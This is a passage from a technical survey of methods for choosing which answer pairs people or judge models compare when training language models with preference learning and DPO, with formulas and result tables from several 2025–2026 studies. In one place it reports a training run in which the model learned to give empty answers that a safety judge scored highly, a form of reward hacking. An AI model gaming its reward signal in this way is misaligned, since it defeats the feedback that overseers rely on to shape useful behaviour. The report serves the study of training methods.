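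Wu and colleagues then trained a real robot from scratch on three tasks, with 500 to 720 comparisons each and no human labels. Someone still had to put the object back by hand after every 50 steps, about 360 times for the drawer, over at least five hours of robot time. At the three to five seconds per query of the 2017 experiments, having a person answer all 720 comparisons would have added at most an hour.

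## Selecting comparisons for language models

When the agent is a language model, the rater sees a prompt and two answers in each query and picks the better answer. Most methods treat a whole answer as a single action, so there is no trajectory to cut into segments. The learner has to choose which prompts to use and which two answers to compare for each.

A language model can easily write more answers to compare, whereas a robot has to act in its environment to produce another clip. Sixteen answers to one prompt make 120 possible pairs. If their true rewards follow a bell curve, then on average two random answers differ by 1.1 standard deviations, and the best and worst of the 16 differ by 3.5. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore proposes generating many answers and paying people to label only the most informative pairs.

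Also, a pretrained language model can already write a decent answer to most prompts, whereas a simulated walker begins by twitching. The labels mainly steer the language model towards its better answers, so selecting comparisons could save less labelling. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found different savings, and in some of them selecting comparisons made the results worse.

### Training without a separate reward model

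Many of these tests use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the usual goal of raising the reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_0$. The best policy for that goal has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, not the rater's consistency. Taking logarithms and rearranging shows what reward a given best policy implies:

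$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. DPO therefore uses $\beta \log (\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$, called the policy's implicit reward, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss on the labels. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was at the start. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other gives a reward difference of 0.14 and a predicted preference of 53%.

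In the usual loop, labels improve the reward model, and the policy then trains on other answers that the reward model scores. DPO trains the policy on the labelled pairs themselves, so a pair that would resolve uncertainty about the reward may still be a poor training example.

### A test that random choice won

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random pairs with an active rule. At each step, the current model wrote several answers to each prompt, a judge model labelled some of the pairs, and DPO updated the policy. The active rule first keeps the prompts with the highest estimated entropy,

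$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(y^{(m)} \mid x),$$

where $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(M)}$ are the model's answers. The score is high if the model gives its own answers a low probability. (As written, it also favours prompts with long answers, since every extra word lowers an answer's probability.) From these prompts, the rule takes the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

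Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness and helpfulness, both from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and general instructions from UltraFeedback. They measured the win rate, which is how often a judge rated the trained model's answers above the starting model's. The judges were three reward models (DeBERTa, which is weak; Skywork, which is strong; and Beaver, which specialises in safety) and three sizes of GPT-5. The researchers also tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check that the trained models hadn't lost their general abilities.

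The reported results cover 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with three runs each. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of them, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows six of the 27, with the change in benchmark accuracy in percentage points.

| Task, judge, model | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
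| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 74% | 73% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 93% | 82% | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

A cycle of choosing, labelling and updating took 181 seconds with the active rule, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds it took with random pairs.

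The exception is Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With random pairs, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 10 points under the Beaver judge and 12 under the DeBERTa judge, while with selection it barely changed. Results varied widely between runs, because some runs with random pairs collapsed and others didn't. In one collapse with the Beaver judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to none by step 500, while the win rate rose above 70%, presumably because an empty answer can't be harmful.

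Oh and colleagues conclude that selection may steady fragile training runs, but that this benefit is too small to justify the extra time. Even the steadying effect isn't reliable. On UltraFeedback with the DeBERTa judge, the drop in the last row of the table occurred with selected pairs, not random ones. With the Skywork judge, both Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average, whether the learner selected pairs or chose them at random.

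They acknowledge the main limits, which are that the experiment tested one selection rule, used two sources of data and included no model above 7 billion parameters. The choice of rule matters most, because this one has a weakness that other rules don't share. It picks pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, but training starts with the policy equal to the starting model, so every implicit reward is zero and the first choices are arbitrary. Later, a large difference means that the policy already predicts the label confidently. If it predicts the label with 95% confidence and is right, the gradient from that label is scaled by only 0.05. *ActiveDPO* (2025) similarly objects that choosing pairs by their predicted reward difference selects pairs the learner already orders correctly as its estimates improve. The experiment is strong evidence against this rule for small models, but weaker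 evidence against selection in general.

### Better rewards from recorded human labels

Zhao and Jun, whose argument for asking about near-ties came up earlier, measured the reward itself and got a positive result. Their goal is to order every pair in a fixed pool correctly. Let $z$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair, $\theta^*$ the true weights, and $\lambda$ the share of the labels that each pair receives. They look for

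$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_\lambda \max_z \frac{\lVert z \rVert_{H(\lambda)^{-1}}}{|z^\top \theta^*|}.$$

The numerator is the uncertainty about the pair's reward difference that would remain after dividing the labels this way, and the denominator is the true difference. A pair whose rewards differ by 2 can therefore be left with ten times as much uncertainty as one whose rewards differ by 0.2. Ordinary optimal design has no such denominator and is meant to measure both equally well. Because $\theta^*$ is unknown, the learner works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the weights, drops the pairs whose order is already clear and recalculates how to divide the next labels.

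The number of labels this takes depends on the particular set of pairs, whereas worst-case bounds do not. Its leading term grows with $\rho^*$, the square of the smallest value the formula above can reach. Ignoring logarithms and constants, no method that is reliable on all such problems can reduce this term by more than a factor of about 3 if the rewards in a pair differ by at most 3, or about 19 if they differ by at most 5.

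The bound's other terms can be very large. For Zhao and Jun's synthetic test, with 100 pairs and 15 features, the formula for the warm-up phase alone gives more than six million labels if the permitted chance of failure is 5%, while the version they ran used 75.

Their second algorithm is much simpler. It scores each pair by the uncertainty about its reward difference minus the estimated size of that difference, and selects the highest-scoring pair for human comparison.

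| Pair | Estimated difference | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

A rule based on uncertainty alone would select comparison A, although its order is already clear. A rule that favors the closest comparison would select B. The greedy algorithm selects C, which has the most uncertainty left to resolve.

Zhao and Jun tested this algorithm on pairs from Anthropic's dataset that people had already labelled. They used a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to turn the text into features, and trained only a linear reward on those features, using the labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the greedy algorithm ordered unseen pairs more accurately than random choice and four other rules. The closest-call rule improved slowly at first but ended up nearly as accurate as the greedy algorithm. Optimal design did well early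 on, then stopped improving.

Zhao and Jun then used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and scored the picks with two larger reward models. The greedy algorithm's picks scored higher than those of every other rule at all three label budgets, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Picking from eight answers is a mild form of optimisation, where reward accuracy tends to predict results well. They did not train a policy on the learned rewards, and they leave open how reward accuracy affects the final model.

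### The same comparisons, two verdicts

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured both outcomes on the same data. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, a rule picked two of them, and a judge model scored the pair. The researchers trained a language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model on each resulting dataset. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points, on four benchmarks for the DPO-trained model and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

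| Rule | Pair it picks | Gain with DPO | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that might each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's answer against a small model's | 13.7 | 10.0 |

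Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparisons worked about as well as choosing at random for training a reward model, but the same comparisons were clearly worse than random ones for DPO.

The rules designed to select two excellent answers did so, but the answers were too similar for DPO to learn much from the contrast. Rules that selected pairs with a large gap in quality did far better. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen this way, DPO produced better models than with 60,000 random ones. Much of the lead came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, but DeltaUCB also beat random choice on mathematics and truthfulness.

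Choosing pairs with a large gap is nearly the opposite of choosing them by information gain, since their labels are easy to predict. DeltaQwen uses no labels and treats the 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. It had the highest DPO score but was by far the worst for reward models, and it did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. DeltaUCB stayed near the top with both.

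Oh and colleagues' rule also favours large gaps, but it measures them only by the policy's own implicit reward. A separate reward model can identify a pair with a real gap in quality that the policy's implicit reward hardly reflects yet, and DPO can learn a lot from such a pair.

### Tests where selection helped the trained model

The largest reported reduction in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. The team trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and a separate reward model, updating both after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the Gemma model generated 16 answers, and the team collected a label for the pair on which 100 small networks in the reward model disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a standard method that used 200,000.

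Choosing pairs at random can waste labels. In one of their examples, the model was asked whether a comment was positive or negative and wrote both "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label on that pair would teach nothing. The rule instead picked "positive" and "Neutral".

Part of the tenfold saving comes from collecting labels on the current model's answers, which also helped the robots in earlier sections. The standard method collected all its labels on the starting model's answers. Asghari and colleagues find a further large gain from choosing which pairs to compare. Their projected thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

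Their method also sends the most uncertain pair to the rater, while training the policy on both that pair and the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest. Versions without a reward model were not competitive.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) makes a similar division. Several reward models each pick the best of 20 answers to a prompt. If their picks are widely split, the prompt goes to the rater. Otherwise the reward models label the pair they are most confident about, and the policy trains on that pseudo-label. AERO discards pairs with close to even odds. The reward models learn only from the rater's labels, which avoids the confirmation bias that affected SURF.

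With the same number of rater labels, AERO reached higher win rates than ordinary online DPO on models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. But it also trained on many extra pseudo-labelled pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of choosing which prompts go to the rater. A test on an 8-billion-parameter model had only one run.

Han and colleagues choose all their pairs before collecting any labels, which suits projects that send work to annotators in bulk. Their criterion estimates how much errors in the fitted model would lower the quality of the final policy. IDRL does the same for robots with a different method. Han and colleagues report that their criterion needed fewer labels than common selection rules when training with DPO on film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset.

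### Choosing prompts by preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, choose prompts instead of pairs. They generate several answers to a prompt, use a reward model to predict the preference between every two of them, and compute

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{y,y'}\big[\hat P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

Each pair counts in both orders, so the average prediction is always 0.5. If all the answers are equally good, every prediction is 0.5 and the variance is zero. If there are two answers whose rewards differ by 2, the predictions are 0.88 and 0.12 and the variance is 0.15, out of a maximum of 0.25. "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because the answers barely differ, while a request for help with hacking can have a high variance because the answers range from refusals to instructions.

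Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times $\text{PVar}^{1/3}$. A prompt with almost no variance therefore changes the model very little. A high-variance prompt may also produce a small update, because the result is only an upper bound. The cube root also makes the bound loose, since a thousandfold drop in variance lowers it only tenfold.

They trained two models on the highest-variance half of the prompts, a random half, or the lowest-variance half. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

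| Model and prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

High variance was best every time, but its lead over random prompts ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 points.

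In a separate test, training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the whole dataset. Guo and colleagues present this as a saving in human annotation, but UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, as Melikidze and colleagues describe. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also classes them as synthetic. The test had no random 10% for comparison, so it doesn't separate the effect of high variance from that of training on a smaller set. The 10% figure also doesn't count the preference data used to train the reward model that measured the variance.

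### Why the results disagree

The table compares the designs of six of these studies.

| Study | Source of answers | Source of labels | Trained a policy? | Chosen against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Jun | Fixed pool | People | No | Better |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 other models | Language model | Yes | Worse or much better, depending on the rule |
| Guo and colleagues | Starting model | Reward model | Yes | Slightly better |
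| Asghari and colleagues | Current model | Reward model | Yes | Better |
| Singhal and colleagues | Current model | Reward model | Yes | Better, with extra pseudo-labels |
| Oh and colleagues | Current model | Reward models and GPT-5 | Yes | Usually no better, often worse |

The studies disagree partly because some measured the reward and others measured the trained model, but three of the positive results in the table come from trained models. Asghari and colleagues and Singhal and colleagues used a separate reward model to estimate uncertainty, while Oh and colleagues used the policy's own probabilities. That difference probably matters more than whether a study used DPO or another training method, since AERO also uses DPO.

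The source of the answers affects how much they differ in quality. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible answers, so a rule that looks for large gaps can find pairs that random selection often misses. Answers from a single model are more alike, but they are also the ones the policy needs feedback on, so even a random pair is relevant. QPA, the robotics method that drew random pairs from recent behaviour, benefited in the same way.

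Random selection is therefore a stronger baseline in some studies than in others. In Guo and colleagues' main test, only the prompts were chosen at random. The pair for every prompt was still the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest, which may be why the gains were small. Model size may matter too. *ActiveDPO* found that selection rules gave more similar results on larger models, and predicts the same with very noisy labels. Oh and colleagues leave open what would happen at 70 billion parameters or more.

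Results are similarly split when the labels are used to evaluate models instead of training them. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) looked for the best of several models for each prompt, and needed significantly fewer comparisons when they chose which models to compare. But in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), choosing the prompts with the most uncertain outcome, or with the least similar answers, was worse than choosing prompts at random for finding the better model. With several candidates, the learner can stop comparing models that are clearly worse. To decide which model is better overall, it probably needs typical prompts, since unusual ones can mislead it.

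Most of these labels came from models, so it is hard to say how much human effort selection would save. Tests with such labels can also overstate the benefit of rules that select close comparisons, because people would find those comparisons harder to judge. Asghari and colleagues reduced this problem by adding Bradley-Terry noise to their simulated choices. Of the six studies in the table, only Zhao and Jun's used labels from people, and those labels already existed.

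Whether a selection rule saves time also depends on who supplies the labels. Oh and colleagues' learner could have completed 20 cycles with random pairs in the time their rule took for one, so if a model supplies the labels, it may be faster to label more pairs. If people have to read the answers, a rule that saves even a few comparisons is worth three minutes of computing per batch.
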